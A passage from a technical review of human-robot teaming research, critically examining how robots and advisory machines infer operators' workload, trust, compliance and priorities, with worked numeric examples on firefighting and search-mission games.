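The POMDP policy averaged 23.8 fires in simulation and 23.4 with real people, but the simulated scores varied more widely. A quarter of simulated missions scored 12.0 or less, while no real mission with this policy scored below 14. The best simulated missions reached 44.5 fires, the total for a team that performs well in manual mode for the full ten minutes, but nobody in either group put out more than 39. The close match between the averages may therefore be partly luck.

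### Heart and eye data from different people

The classifiers did much worse with the new operators. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of good windows and the share of bad windows that a classifier labels correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Robot mode and alarms | Balanced accuracy, first group | Balanced accuracy, new operators |
|---|---|---|
| Manual, alarms on | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Manual, alarms off | 0.69 | 0.53 |
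| Automatic, alarms on | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Automatic, alarms off | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The last classifier classified 237 of 238 windows as good performance. Some of the decline may come from the labels, since good performance in the second group meant the top quarter of a different set of missions, played with different policies. Angelotti and colleagues had also tuned the classifiers on people left out of the training data, so testing within one group of 18 didn't show how poorly the classifiers would do with the next group.

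A machine that doesn't account for this decline gives too much weight to its readings. Suppose it starts with a 50% probability of good performance and gets three reports of good performance in automatic mode with the alarms on. If performance doesn't change in the meantime, the probability rises to 86% with the first group's error rates, but it should rise only to 56% with the new operators' rates.

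Angelotti and colleagues say they generated so many versions of the POMDP because they expected problems of this kind, but the versions varied too little to cover the new operators. In manual mode with the alarms on, the classifier recognised 60% of the first group's good windows, and the generated versions varied around that figure with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. For the new operators the figure was 38%, almost six standard deviations lower. The method treats every window as separate evidence, so it accounts for the uncertainty from having few windows but not from having few people.

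Heart-rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, was one of the two most important inputs to the classifiers. It changes with workload, but its usual level also differs from person to person. To remove these differences, the researchers measured it in each person for a minute at rest before every mission and subtracted the resting value from later readings.

This works only if the resting value is stable. For one person in the first group, it differed by up to a factor of eight between missions. Suppose someone's variability is 50 milliseconds during each of two missions, but their resting value was 20 before the first and 160 before the second. The classifier receives +30 for the first mission and −110 for the second, although the person's heart behaved the same way in both. Subtracting a baseline can therefore add differences between missions while removing differences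 between people. This problem could also affect other systems, such as the one in *POMDP-Based Adaptive Interaction* by Singh, Roy and Chanel, which uses a classifier on heart data to estimate the workload of someone working with a team of drones and feeds the classifier's output into a POMDP.

The machine's belief still contained some information about performance. Across 153 missions, the average probability it assigned to good performance had a rank correlation of 0.33 with the score. The correlation is statistically significant but fairly weak, and it may not reflect the operators' physiology. The classifiers also used the number of burning trees and the water levels, which would be related to the score even if the heart and eye data were useless.

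### The policy left out of the comparison

The policy that always kept the robot in automatic mode had the highest average score. Operators rated it the least demanding, with a median workload of 40 out of 100, compared with 65 for the POMDP policy and 71 for the MDP policy. They also gave it the highest median rating for how smoothly they and the robot worked together.

Angelotti and colleagues leave this policy out of their main comparison for three reasons. It wasn't learned from data. It gave operators an easier task, to show the best average score the game allows. And they argue that operators in critical missions have to stay alert and in control because they are responsible for what happens.

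The first reason is weak, because the random policy did not come from data either. The second is more an advantage of the policy than a reason to exclude it. The machine had to decide how to divide the work, and the POMDP policy could have chosen automatic mode in every window.

The third reason is better. An operator who hasn't driven for nine minutes may be slow to notice a problem or take over. But the reward counted only fires, so the planner didn't optimize for keeping the operator involved. If alertness is worth losing two fires, the designers should have included it in the reward or measured it in the experiment. The policy that did best by the researchers' measure didn't monitor the operator. However, they report no test of whether its lead over the POMDP policy was significant, and its worst mission scored lower.

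The training data may explain why the planner didn't find this policy. Operators told the researchers that constant automation let them concentrate on the water tank because they trusted the robot to do its part. In the first group, the mode could change every ten seconds, so operators could rarely settle into that routine. If both modes were equally likely, the robot had a 1 in 32 chance of staying in its current mode for a full minute. Random switching shows how each mode affects the mission immediately, but provides little evidence about what happens when the operator is left with one job.

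### When the choice model is slightly wrong

Unlike the firefighter system, a machine that infers priorities also depends on its model of how an operator's priorities lead to choices. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof by Skalse and Abate that if this model is wrong, the inferred reward will almost always be wrong too. A small error in the reward may do little harm, so a designer needs to know how large the error could be.

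*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) compares the reward weights inferred with an assumed choice model to those the correct model would give. It measures the assumed model's error by KL divergence, which is zero when the model predicts exactly the right probabilities and grows as its predictions get worse.

The first result applies to continuous actions, such as joystick movements. For any data and any assumed model, there is a possible operator who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible.

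The proof constructs an operator who, with certain priorities, strongly favours the exact movements in the recording, such as a joystick angle of 31.70 degrees but not 31.71. These preferences cover such tiny ranges that they hardly change the operator's overall behaviour, but they make the recorded movements far more probable under those priorities. A machine with the ordinary model doesn't account for this at all. Real people don't steer this way, and Hong and colleagues consider the case unlikely in practice.

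Their second result gives a limit:

expected squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

This holds only if the data single out one reward and the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward weights, curves downwards by at least c everywhere. The curvature condition rules out cases in which raising a weight makes an action less likely and then more likely. It also requires every decision to provide some information about the weights.

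The size of c determines whether the limit is useful. Suppose a new operator with w = 0.8 decides without advice at sites with a threat probability of 0.5. Their rationality coefficient is 0.5, but the machine assumes 1 because earlier operators were more consistent. The operator sends the robot 73% of the time, while the machine's model predicts 88% for that weight. With unlimited decisions, the machine infers w = 0.73 instead of 0.8.

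If the designer knows that w lies between 0.5 and 0.9, c is 6.4 and the formula limits the typical error to 0.16, while the actual error is 0.07. If w could be anywhere from 0 to 1, c falls to 0.01, because operators who hardly care about health almost never send the robot, so their decisions give little information about their exact weight. The limit on the squared error is then about 16, which is useless because the squared error can't exceed 1.

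Hong and colleagues also show that when operators misunderstand how their actions work or care too little about the future, the divergence is at most proportional to the size of the bias. But the factor can be very large. For a misunderstanding about how actions work, it is 4,000 with two actions, rewards of up to 10 and a discount factor of 0.9. The result shows that improving the model will eventually help, but a designer can't use it to judge whether the present model is good enough.

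Their experiments are more encouraging, because small errors in the choice model never led to large errors in the inferred reward. In three small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often they would slip or were too short-sighted. In a spacecraft-landing game, simulated pilots misjudged their engines or were still learning.

They then recorded 10 real people playing the landing game. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained one program to imitate all 10 players, mixed it in varying proportions with a nearly perfect player, and used each mixture as the choice model. The inferred landing site became more accurate as the model became more like the real players.

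This experiment supports work on better choice models, but it tests only one unknown number and a smooth path from a wrong model to the right one. Pooling the players also hides their differences, so the experiment can't show how well a model of nine players would work for the tenth. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the limit when its conditions don't hold could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

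### From the simulation to a real mission

Both groups of firefighters played in a simulation, so the experiment changed the operator but not the stakes. Suppose someone acts in the simulation as if their weight on health is w = 0.6, but real injuries matter three times as much to them as simulated ones, while delays matter the same. Their weight on health in a real mission is then 0.82. They want the armoured robot at any threat above 0.22, but a machine that uses the weight from the simulation won't recommend it below 0.67.

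The change could also go the other way if someone inside the building needs urgent care, because a delay may then matter much more than it did in the game. If injuries and delays both matter three times as much, the operator's priorities w stay the same, but the operator may choose more consistently than the choice model from the game predicts.

Researchers could measure such effects by having the same people make matching decisions in a simulation and in a real mission. The firefighter system would make part of this comparison easy, because Drougard and colleagues built one interface that controls either the simulated robot or a real one. But a real robot in a laboratory puts nobody in serious danger, so the comparison would reveal more about the effects of the simulator's physics than about the effects of danger.

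Simulators are also incomplete. Suppose the real armoured robot fails to protect the team 40% of the time, and an experienced operator with w = 0.8 therefore sends it less often. At sites with a threat probability of 0.5, a machine whose simulator omits these failures would infer w = 0.69, because it would attribute the operator's choices to less concern about health instead of knowledge of the robot.

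Rare events cause problems even when the simulator includes them. Drougard and colleagues point out that recordings may contain few or no examples of unusual situations, which makes estimates of how often those situations occur poor. If something goes wrong in one mission in a hundred, there is a 48% chance that it never happens in 72 missions. A model that simply counts events would then give it a probability of zero.

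They proposed putting the game online to collect more data. Remote players can't provide heart and eye data, so they planned to use the online recordings to learn how people act and a smaller laboratory group to learn how the signals relate to hidden states. This would help with rare events, but it adds another change of operator, since online players may not act like the people who would do the job.

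### Rewards that depend on accidental details

A learned reward can also depend on details that merely accompanied what the operator cared about. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who shows a robot how to keep a cup of coffee away from a laptop. The robot may learn to avoid laptops, even though the person meant it to keep liquids away from anything water could damage. Both rewards fit the demonstrations, but they lead to different advice about carrying an empty box past the laptop or a glass of water past a phone.

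A reward that fits the training situations can still assign arbitrary values to something new. If someone has taught a robot to pack a paintbrush for an art class, the learned reward may assign any value to modelling clay.

GIFT keeps the learned reward and changes how the robot represents new situations when scoring them. A language model compares the person's demonstrations with movements the person didn't prefer, and writes a short description of the intent, such as "pack art supplies". It then picks out the new objects relevant to that intent. The robot scores each relevant object as if it were the matching object from training, and treats everything else as a distraction. For example, clay gets the reward learned for a paintbrush.

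Amin and colleagues tested this in four simulated tasks with more than 50 new objects. In each task, the program predicted which of two robot movements the person would prefer. GIFT did better than methods that matched objects by appearance or by name, which confused paintbrushes with broomsticks and toothbrushes. It also did better than the same language model without a stated intent. Its lead over the next best method was 20% in the packing and storing tasks and 7% in the two simpler ones.

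A programmed reward generated the preferences in these tests, so the results don't show how well GIFT predicts what people want. In a smaller test with demonstrations on a real robot arm, GIFT correctly favoured modelling clay as an art supply and a phone as a valuable. The method also assumes that the robot already has accurate descriptions of the objects around it. The language model may describe the intent too broadly or too narrowly, and GIFT cannot decline to answer when unsure.

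For the search mission, GIFT could help with only part of the problem. Suppose every dangerous site in training was a brick building, and the learned reward penalises entering brick buildings unprotected. A description such as "avoid injuries without wasting time" would help the machine recognise a dangerous wooden building, but the machine couldn't learn from it how many seconds of delay are worth accepting to avoid an injury.

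### Learning with four robots and helping with twelve

What a system learns from an operator's choices can carry over when the operator stays the same and only the number of robots changes. *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019) studies one person who supervises several robots and can drive only one at a time. People can watch four robots and choose sensibly which to drive, but they can't keep up with twelve. The system learns from a person's choices among four robots, then decides for that person which of twelve to drive.

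The method uses the softmax choice model with a score for each robot's situation. The score doesn't depend on the other robots, so the same formula works for any number of them. The method also avoids a mistake that a simpler classifier, which sorts situations into "intervene" and "don't intervene", would make. When an operator drives robot 3, the classifier would learn that robot 1 was fine, even though robot 1 may also need help, just less urgently.

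In tests with simulated operators and twelve robots, the softmax model picked the same robot as the operator's true scoring rule 79% of the time, compared with 32% for the classifier. Twelve people then tried the system in a video game where robots had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. Their teams scored significantly higher when the system chose the robot than when the participants did.

Users also found the task easier with assistance, rating its ease at 4.5 out of 7, compared with 2.9 without it. They felt more successful at first too, but that difference was no longer significant after they saw their scores. In a pilot study, Swamy and colleagues had only highlighted the suggested robot and left the choice to the user. People tended to find this confusing and preferred the system to switch for them.

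The choice model for four robots probably wouldn't predict what an overloaded person does with twelve. The system doesn't have to predict this, because it estimates which robot the person would choose if they had time to look at them all. The person's priorities still apply with twelve robots, even when they are too overloaded to act on them.

The operator stayed the same, however. Swamy and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person. One model predicted that its user would take over near the goal, and another predicted takeovers near health packs. Each person had trained their own robots by demonstration, and the robots failed in different places. Using the first person's model would have drawn the second person's attention to the wrong robots. The method also worked with real robots, but that demonstration involved only one user, one of the researchers, and went from two robots to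 three.

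## Fitting the model to a new operator

A machine assigned to a new operator has records of other people and will soon have a few of the new operator's decisions. Designers have used these two sources in four ways, which differ in how much data they need from each.

| Remedy | Needed from earlier operators | Needed from the new operator |
|---|---|---|
| Population prior | Enough decisions per person to show how priorities vary | Nothing to begin with; later decisions update the prior |
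| Operator types | Records that fall into a few distinct groups | A short demonstration, a questionnaire or some live decisions |
| Personal parameters in a shared model | Records from many people, kept separate by person | Enough decisions to estimate a few numbers |
| Online adaptation | Nothing, apart from a rough idea of how people may behave | Frequent, informative responses during the mission |

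### Starting from what earlier operators wanted

Bayesian IRL can start from any prior, so the easiest remedy is to start from a better one, built from the records of earlier operators. Suppose half of those operators have a health weight w of 0.6 and the other half 0.8. If the designer pools all their decisions as though one person had made them, the prior has a narrow peak between the two values, based on so much data that forty decisions from a new operator hardly move it. If the designer estimates w separately for each operator and averages the resulting distributions, the prior keeps both groups. It will be slightly too wide, because it also includes the uncertainty about each earlier operator, but a new operator's decisions can correct a prior that is too wide more easily than one that is too narrow.

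Bhat and Shi, with Lyons and Yang, took the averaging approach and tested it in two experiments presented in March 2024. Their recordings came from the 45 participants in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), who played a slightly different version of the game. Deploying the armoured robot took about 10 seconds in that version and 15 in the newer one. If the delay from one deployment is the unit of time, someone who thinks an injury is as bad as a 30-second delay has w = 0.75 in the older version and w = 0.67 in the newer one. A population prior can therefore be wrong about new operators even if people haven't changed.

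In the first experiment, 30 students worked with machines that started from the population prior. In the second, 24 students worked with machines that started with every value of w equally likely. Each student completed three missions of 40 sites, one with each version of the machine:

- The non-learner has fixed weights and assumes that the operator shares them.
- The non-adaptive learner infers the operator's weights and uses them to predict trust and decisions, but still bases its advice on its own fixed weights.
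- The adaptive learner adopts the weights it infers.

| Measure | Prior | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0 to 1) | Population | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| | Uniform | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | Population | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| | Uniform | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on the machine (1 to 7) | Population | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
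| | Uniform | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Team performance (0 to 100) | Population | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| | Uniform | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

With the uniform prior, students trusted the adaptive learner significantly more than either alternative, followed more of its advice and felt less frustrated. With the population prior, the only significant difference was that students intended to rely less on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments made it less predictable, but the difference could also be due to chance. They compared the machines on seven measures, and if the measures were independent and the machines equivalent, at least one significant difference would appear about 30% of the time.

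Team performance didn't differ significantly in either experiment. As Bhat and colleagues point out, the students could see the threat level and the search times, so they could usually decide for themselves whatever the machine advised. In this game, a better-aligned machine mostly changed how the students felt about its advice.

The source of the two non-adaptive machines' fixed weights also matters. Bhat and colleagues state that the uniform prior set these weights as well in an earlier experiment with 12 students. Bhat and Shi imply the same for the larger experiments, because they attribute the uniform results of the first of these to the machine's reward already being close to the operators' own.

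If so, replacing the prior changed the baselines along with the learner. The mean of a uniform prior is w = 0.5, and with the costs used in the simulations, a machine with that weight never gains by sending the armoured robot, however high the threat. An operator who always went in unprotected would have lost 115 health points at the 23 sites with a threat. Learning therefore did better than a poor fixed weight in the second experiment, but made no measurable improvement over a sensible one in the first.

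Average trust was 0.73 and 0.71 for the machines with a fixed population weight, and 0.65 for the adaptive learner that started from scratch. The two experiments used different students, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that for operators this similar, a single weight taken from earlier students was at least as useful as learning from each operator over forty sites.

The drone's reports may help explain why. In the simulations, they cluster around 0.1 for empty sites and 0.9 for sites with a threat. An operator with w = 0.6 wants to use the robot when the threat level is above 0.67, and one with w = 0.75 wants to use it above 0.33. Both would get the same recommendation after a report near 0.1 or 0.9, so if the experiments used similar reports, estimating w for each operator would seldom have changed a recommendation. Individual estimates would matter more with ambiguous reports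 or a more varied group of operators. Bhat and Shi acknowledge that such an accurate prior would be harder to get for a more diverse population.

### When the wrong weights cost trust

Bhat and colleagues varied how common threats were in their simulations. When the simulated operator and the machine had different weights, trust at the end of the mission stayed high if threats were rare and fell if they were common.

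This follows because the simulated operators judge advice by how it turned out, using their own weights. Suppose a machine with w = 0.5 always advises going in unprotected. An operator with w above 0.5 will regret this advice at exactly the sites that contain a threat, so the advice looks right 70% of the time when 30% of sites contain one, but only 30% of the time when 70% do. To an operator with w below 0.5, the advice looks right at every site, so adapting to them brings no extra trust.

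Matching weights don't guarantee trust either. When the operator and the machine were both extremely averse to injury, simulated trust was generally low. If both have w = 0.9 and a site has a threat probability of 0.3, going in unprotected has an expected penalty of 2.7 and using the robot has a penalty of 1, so the machine rightly recommends the robot. But 70% of the time there is no threat, and the operator sees only a wasted delay. An operator who judges advice by its results will lose trust in the machine even though it is doing what they would want. Bhat and colleagues conclude that complete alignment may not always be best and suggest looking for a middle ground. Since the advice is sound, a simpler remedy might be a display that reminds operators what the risk was before the search.

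The results of the 24-person experiment, where 57.5% of sites had threats, match the simulations for dangerous missions. The claim about safer missions depends on simulated operators whose trust follows the model exactly.

### Sorting operators into types

A population prior allows any value of w. If operators instead fall into a few distinct groups, the machine can learn one model per group and then only has to identify the new operator's group. Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues developed such a method for industrial robots in *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014). They argue that people working in teams tend to use only a few high-level strategies, even when individual preferences vary a lot.

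The data are sequences in which two partners take turns acting. The program describes each type of person by a table of probabilities for the next action given the last one. It starts with random tables and assigns each sequence to the type that makes it most probable. It then recalculates each table by counting, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. This is a variant of expectation maximisation in which each sequence belongs wholly to one type.

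The program tries between 2 and 10 types, with 20 random starts for each number. Adding types always improves the fit, so the program subtracts a penalty that grows with the number of probabilities to estimate. With six possible actions, each extra type adds 30 probabilities. For 20 recorded sequences, this raises the penalty by 45, so the program keeps an extra type only if it makes the recordings about e⁴⁵ times more probable. Small data sets therefore produce few types, however much people actually vary.

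For each type, the program then estimates a reward with Abbeel and Ng's method. The type is the hidden variable in a POMDP, and the robot can observe the other variables. A new worker demonstrates a few sequences, and the robot calculates how likely each type would be to produce them. If the worker's actions are informative enough, the robot can skip the demonstrations and update its belief about the type during the task. Nikolaidis and colleagues report that the resulting policies did about as well as those from a model written by hand by an expert.

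The weakness of this approach is that a new operator may not fit any of the known types. Suppose the machine's model in the search mission includes only two types, with w = 0.55 and w = 0.9, and the new operator has w = 0.7. All three have a rationality coefficient of 1 and decide without advice at 40 sites with a threat probability of 0.5. The type with w = 0.55 would send the robot 15% of the time and the type with w = 0.9 would send it 97% of the time, while the new operator sends it 62% of the time.

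| Robot sent, out of 40 | Chance of this happening | What the machine believes |
|---|---|---|
| 25 times or fewer | 58% | At least 97% certain that w = 0.55 |
| 26 times | 12% | 85% certain that w = 0.9 |
| 27 times or more | 30% | Over 99% certain that w = 0.9 |

The machine almost always assigns a high probability to one of the two types, even though both are wrong, and which one it favors depends on chance. Bayes' rule compares the types only with each other, so a record that is extremely improbable under both can still give one of them a probability near 1.

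A designer can guard against this by adding a catch-all type that allows any frequency of sending. Suppose the catch-all starts with a probability of 1%. If the operator sends the robot at six of the first ten sites, the catch-all's probability rises to 59%. The machine should then estimate this operator individually or fall back on advice that suits a wide range of operators.

Nikolaidis and colleagues recognise that a fixed set of types is limiting, but accept this because learning a model from scratch for each person takes far more data. This trade-off makes sense for naturally distinct strategies, such as the order in which someone assembles parts, but less so for a weight that can take any value, because the boundaries between types are then partly arbitrary.

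### Types of trust

People also differ in how their trust responds to what happens. In a 2022 experiment by Bhat and colleagues, 45 people searched 100 sites and rated their trust after each one. The researchers fitted a trust model to each person's first 20 ratings, updated it every five sites, and grouped people by how far the model's predictions were from their ratings and by their average trust.

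They found three groups. "Bayesian decision makers" had generally high trust, which the model predicted well. "Disbelievers" were also predictable, but their trust stayed low. The trust of "oscillators" changed quickly and was hard to predict. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) had already found the same three patterns. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) found them again in people using an automated threat detector, with 91 Bayesian decision makers, 25 disbelievers and 14 oscillators.

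All three studies grouped people by the same two measures, which makes their similar results less surprising. Williams and colleagues looked instead at how people reacted to good and bad performance and found different groups, so the types depend on what the researcher chooses to measure.

The "oscillator" type is also unusual because people belong to it largely by not fitting the trust model, much like the catch-all in the example above. Once a machine has identified an oscillator, it shouldn't rely on its trust estimate, but the label doesn't indicate what to use instead. Bhat and colleagues similarly say that a person's type could help decide whether a machine with a trust model is suitable for them.

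If personality predicted the type, a questionnaire could assign newcomers before their first mission. In the 2022 experiment, disbelievers expected significantly less of automation than the other groups and were less extroverted than oscillators. But differences between group averages may not help much in classifying an individual. In the 2024 study, the groups' average scores for general willingness to trust machines ranged from 3.05 to 3.29 out of 5, while the standard deviations within the groups were between 0.44 and 0.69. A questionnaire would also have to classify people more accurately than assuming that everyone is a Bayesian decision maker, which would have been right for 70% of those participants.

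### A shared model with personal parameters

A machine can use one model for everyone and adjust a few numbers for each person, instead of choosing among a few complete models. The search-mission model already works this way, with the same formulas for all operators but different values of w, trust and the rationality coefficient. When a task is too complicated for a designer to know which numbers matter, a program can try to learn them.

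*Co-adaptive Human Machine Teaming with a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Jensen, 2019), a presentation for MIT Lincoln Laboratory, describes two methods that lead toward fitting a model to a new operator. One of them, Gombolay and colleagues' 2016 apprenticeship scheduling, learns how experts choose the next task. Whenever an expert picks a task, the program compares its features with those of each task the expert passed over. Each comparison gives one positive example and, with the signs reversed, one negative example, so a decision among 20 tasks gives 38 examples. The program then fits a decision tree that estimates which of two tasks an expert would prefer. To predict the next choice, it compares every available task with all the others and picks the one with the highest total score.

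This makes good use of each decision, but a tree fitted to everyone's data learns a single set of habits. If half of the experts start with the nearest task and the other half with the most urgent one, the tree may predict neither group well. Paleja and Gombolay (2019) address this with personalised embeddings, short lists of numbers that the program learns for each person and feeds into a neural network along with the current situation. The program trains the network on everyone's demonstrations and fits each person's embedding to their own. For a new operator, it can keep the network fixed and learn only the embedding during use.

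Fitting an embedding takes less data from a new operator than fitting a whole model, but the network can only represent differences seen among earlier operators. The embedding's numbers also have no agreed meaning, unlike w, so a designer can't easily tell whether they reflect priorities, skill or a habit picked up in training. Jensen's presentation describes converting the network into a readable decision tree, which would make this easier to check.

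Jensen's team planned to test a personalised assistant in a rescue game. The player saves victims using rescue workers and a decoy drone, and needs both for a perfect score. Participants first practised, then played long enough to settle on a strategy. The researchers used these games to train the drone's software offline, and the participants then played with the drone without knowing how it had been trained.

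The results in the presentation are preliminary and cover about 25 players and three kinds of drone: one trained without reference to the player, one trained with replays of earlier games, and one with replays plus random variation. Players used fewer resources and reported a lower workload with the drones trained on earlier games. The reported p-values are 0.042 and 0.057, with a note that more data were needed. The condition with a human-trained apprentice had not been run. The planned next steps include completing the analysis of all four conditions, with more than 40 participants and an apprentice that uses personalised embeddings.

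These results suggest that a drone is more helpful if its training includes how people play. They give no evidence about personalised embeddings. They also don't show that the training must include the same person's play, since a drone trained on a stranger's games might have helped just as much. Giving some players a drone trained on someone else's replays would test this.

### Learning whether a new operator complies

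Without earlier records, the machine has to learn everything about a new operator during the mission. *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) presents Bayes-POMCP, a method that learns only how likely a new user is to go along when the robot intervenes.

The user steers a robot across a frozen lake, a grid of 64 squares with holes and slippery patches. The user and the robot can check only the neighbouring squares and sometimes misjudge them, and fog hides part of the map from the user. Each time the user chooses a move, the robot can carry it out, block it or make a different one, with or without an explanation. The team gains 30 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 per step, 10 per fall and 2 each time the user checks the ice with an accurate sensor.

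The robot represents the operator's probability of compliance with a Beta distribution, as some models do for trust. Both parameters start at 1, which makes every probability equally likely. Each compliant response adds 1 to the first parameter, and each refusal adds 1 to the second. After three compliant responses and one refusal, the estimated probability is 4/6, or 0.67. With a prior equivalent to ten earlier responses, eight of them compliant, the robot would estimate 11/14, or 0.79, from the same evidence. The uniform prior lets the robot adapt faster but also makes it more easily misled by its first few observations.

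To choose an action, the robot runs 100 simulations with a variant of the POMCP tree search. In each one, it draws a compliance estimate from its belief and uses it to simulate the user's responses. A simulated user who refuses is equally likely to check the ice or try the same move again.

In tests with simulated users, modelling the user improved scores enough to justify the extra computation. On the 64-square map, Bayes-POMCP took 0.79 seconds per move and averaged 80 points. A version that assumed random user behaviour ran five times as many simulations in 0.71 seconds per move, but averaged 35 points.

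Natarajan and colleagues also ran two experiments with people. In the first, they analysed data from 29 users who played with different styles of intervention, all triggered by the same simple rule. Teams scored highest when the robot took control, but most users liked that style least. They preferred a robot that blocked a move and explained why, although explanations didn't significantly improve the score.

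The second experiment compared Bayes-POMCP with the simple rule and with a version designed to make the team fail. The 25 users in the analysis played two rounds with each. Bayes-POMCP scored significantly higher than both alternatives, and 68% of users liked it best, compared with 20% for the simple rule. Users also trusted it more and were more willing to comply. The abstract says it improved likeability too, but the supplement reports no significant difference from the simple rule on that measure.

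The simple rule looks only one move ahead and always intervenes in the same way, while Bayes-POMCP plans further, varies its interventions and learns about the user, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from learning. A planner with the same search and a fixed, average compliance rate would have been a more informative baseline.

A machine needs to estimate an operator's priorities as well as their compliance. The robot in the lake game doesn't have to infer priorities because both parties share the goal of maximising a known score. In the search mission, an operator may refuse because they distrust the machine or because they value time more than it estimated. A single compliance rate does not distinguish between these reasons, which call for different responses.

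### Operators whose reliability changes

A method that learns quickly from a new operator can also become overconfident if that operator gets tired. In *Learning to Trust*, Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025) study this problem with the roles reversed, so that the machine acts and someone else suggests what to do. Their method treats the suggester's rationality coefficient as a hidden state that can be 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10. The machine updates its belief about the coefficient together with its belief about the task.

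In one version, the coefficient never changes. In the other, it has a 5% chance at each step of switching to another value, so the machine's belief returns to uniform when no suggestions arrive. With five possible values, it gets halfway there in about 11 steps.

Asmar and Kochenderfer tested both versions with simulated suggesters in Tag, a game in which the machine chases a moving target. The machine could ask for a suggestion at any time, but asking used a turn. The table shows the average reward per round; closer to zero is better.

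| Suggester's true coefficient | Never asks | Always assumes 5 | Learns, assuming no change | Learns, allowing for change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | −10.8 | −15.0 | −11.3 | −12.6 |
| 1 | −10.8 | −11.7 | −11.0 | −11.1 |
| 2 | −10.8 | −9.4 | −9.1 | −9.2 |
| 5 | −10.8 | −7.3 | −7.4 | −7.4 |

Learning gave nearly the full benefit of a good suggester and avoided most of the harm from a random one. But with poor suggesters, both learning versions did slightly worse than never asking, because they had to try the advice to find out it was useless. With a random suggester, the version that assumed no change asked only 0.33 times per round, while the version that allowed for change kept checking whether the suggester had improved and asked 5.75 times. When the suggester's quality did change during a series of rounds, the version that allowed for change recovered faster.

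A second task, RockSample, shows a different risk. A robot looks for valuable rocks and loses one point for each question it asks. Neither learning version ever asked, even when the suggester was excellent. A machine that correctly assumed a coefficient of 5 raised its reward from 10.2 to 11.5 by asking. The learning versions started with too little confidence in the suggester to justify a first question, so they never got any answers to learn from. A prior based on earlier suggesters might have justified that question, which is a reason to combine online learning with population data.

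Treating the operator's attention as a hidden state could also keep careless decisions from distorting the estimate of the operator's priorities. The map tool RINAO assumes that mistaken inputs occur at a fixed rate, but a machine that tracked attention could give less weight to a whole run of careless decisions.

Asmar and Kochenderfer used only simulated suggesters, so how well this would work with people is unknown. One suggester gave rough directions based on the target's position instead of following the softmax formula. The learning versions still benefited from its suggestions, scoring about −7.4 compared with about −10.8 without suggestions, so the method doesn't require the choice model to be exactly right.

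### Operators who adapt to the machine

All four remedies become harder to apply when the operator is also learning about the machine. Nikolaidis and colleagues proposed a model of this learning, *bounded-memory adaptation*, which assumes that people respond to the last few interactions instead of the whole history. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) applies the model to jointly controlled robots.

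*Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) illustrates the model with a person and a robot who are carrying a table and can turn it clockwise or counter-clockwise. If they disagree, the person switches to the robot's direction with probability α, called their adaptability. The robot treats α as hidden and has to decide whether to insist on the better direction or give way.

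Suppose α is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.7. The robot's first attempt to insist has a 40% chance of working. If the person doesn't switch, the probability that they are the adaptable type (α = 0.7) falls to 25%, and a second attempt also has a 25% chance of working. If that fails too, a third attempt has a 16% chance. Insisting is therefore worth trying once or twice if the robot's direction is much better, but further attempts are less likely to work. As *Shared Autonomy in Web-based Human Robot Interaction* (2019) argues, a robot that keeps overriding a determined user may also lose their trust, and they may stop using it.

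Always giving way isn't a safe alternative, because the two parties still disagree if both change direction at the same moment. When the person has α = 0.9, a robot that switches immediately resolves the disagreement only 10% of the time, while one that stands firm resolves it 90% of the time. The robot therefore needs an estimate of its partner's adaptability even if its only goal is to reach agreement.

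Adaptation also affects what the machine learns about priorities. Suppose an operator with w = 0.6 works with a machine that starts from a population weight of 0.75. At a threat probability of 0.5, the operator would go in unprotected, but the machine recommends sending the robot. If the operator adapts to these recommendations and gradually starts sending the robot without being told to, their decisions will look like those of someone with w = 0.75. The machine's prediction will then be accurate partly because its recommendations changed the operator's behaviour.

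The trust parameter covers an operator who defers to a particular recommendation, but not one who has absorbed the machine's standards. To separate the two, a designer could have operators make decisions before hearing advice at the first few sites, and again at similar sites later in the mission. If an operator had drifted towards the machine's weights, the early and late decisions would differ. The designer would also need to ask operators whether they had been persuaded or had merely got used to the advice, because the decisions alone wouldn't show which.
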